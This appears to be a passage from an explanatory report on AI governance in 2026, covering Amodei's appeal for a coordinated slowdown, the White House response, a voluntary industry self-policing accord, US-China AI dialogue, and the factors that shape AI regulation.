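By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for binding rules again. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that days before Amodei published his appeal for a slowdown, OpenAI endorsed mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. OpenAI also said it would continue to support some state legislation. Altman then wrote that AI should advance fast, but more slowly than it could, and that American competitive pressure was no excuse for recklessness.

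Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Some other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Critics had accused Amodei of seeking power, but Meta also had an interest in the outcome, since limiting the rate of progress could stop a company that is behind from catching up.

President Trump rejected the appeal the day after Amodei published it. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he said "we can put guardrails" but wanted to keep America's lead over China. The next day he claimed that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate, and that he wanted companies to take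 the lead on safety.

David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He thought they were also worried about lawsuits if one of their products enabled a serious cyberattack. They arguably didn't need permission. Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

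But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement. Johnson made the same argument about countries when he said America couldn't stop because China would overtake it. If that is a good reason for the United States not to slow down alone, it is also a good reason for Anthropic not to.

Congress showed more interest in regulating AI than the president did. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate that week, though a law did not look close. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that members had already introduced dozens of AI bills, some to restrain the industry and others to help it grow.

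On 29 September, 17 days after the appeal, Trump announced an accord with the industry. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among those who signed. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to review the findings. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) points out that nobody can enforce it in court.

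The accord includes the outside scrutiny Amodei had asked for, but none of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe limits the pace of development. That helps explain why Zuckerberg could sign it too. The appeal probably affected the meeting's timing, although Rugaber and colleagues say the meeting was held to address Americans' fears about AI. At the meeting, Amodei said that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

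Voluntary promises like the accord may make laws less likely. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiment, such promises reduced support for strict rules even among government officials. There is no sign yet that the accord had this effect on the public, since most Americans still wanted more regulation in a Navigator Research poll about a week later.

### Talks with China

Amodei had also asked democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Two weeks later, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before. It wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify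 using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter rules. But both governments said the "next exchange" would come by or in November, which suggests they had already begun talking. Their officials had also met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under Biden. Amodei's essay may have made the subject more urgent, but it can't have started these talks.

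According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), President Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. Nothing from either meeting limits how fast a company may develop AI.

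### Fear, requests and rivalry

American officials often cite rivalry with China as their reason for refusing to slow down, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also considers it central to Trump's position. It fits his decision to reject limits on the pace of development while accepting promises that require little. Rivalry also led EU governments to try to protect their own start-ups from the AI Act.

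Rivalry doesn't always prevent regulation. China competes with the United States and had binding rules first. Rivals may also want a way to talk because each fears an accident in the other's laboratories. Competition with China may be a more attractive reason to give for opposing regulation than money. Rugaber and colleagues note that spending on data centres had sped up economic growth and lifted the stock market.

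Companies seem to get the rules they request mainly when those rules require what they already do. Biden's order on test reports followed a voluntary promise to run tests. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans, which the leading companies were already doing. Requests for bigger changes, a licence in 2023 and a limit on the pace of development in 2026, produced no law. The governor vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though he may have had his own reasons, and a handful of cases can't show that the industry can block laws it opposes. In 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to let states keep their AI laws, although several large technology companies had wanted those laws banned.

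Alarming events may affect officials more than AI companies' requests do. Trump's June order came three months before Amodei's appeal and concerned models with advanced hacking abilities. Garekar thought major AI safety legislation was unlikely until something serious went wrong.

Differences in public fear don't explain which countries have passed general AI laws. South Koreans are among the least worried people in Pew's surveys, yet their country's law took effect in January 2026. Americans are among the most worried, but Congress has not passed one. One reason may be that few Americans vote based on candidates' positions on AI.

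Fear has more influence when it concerns something officials or voters can decide directly. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 produced restrictions that the industry had not asked for. In late September, as Congress prepared to leave for the elections, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before then. That measure was fairly weak and aimed at household electricity costs, a common complaint about data centres.
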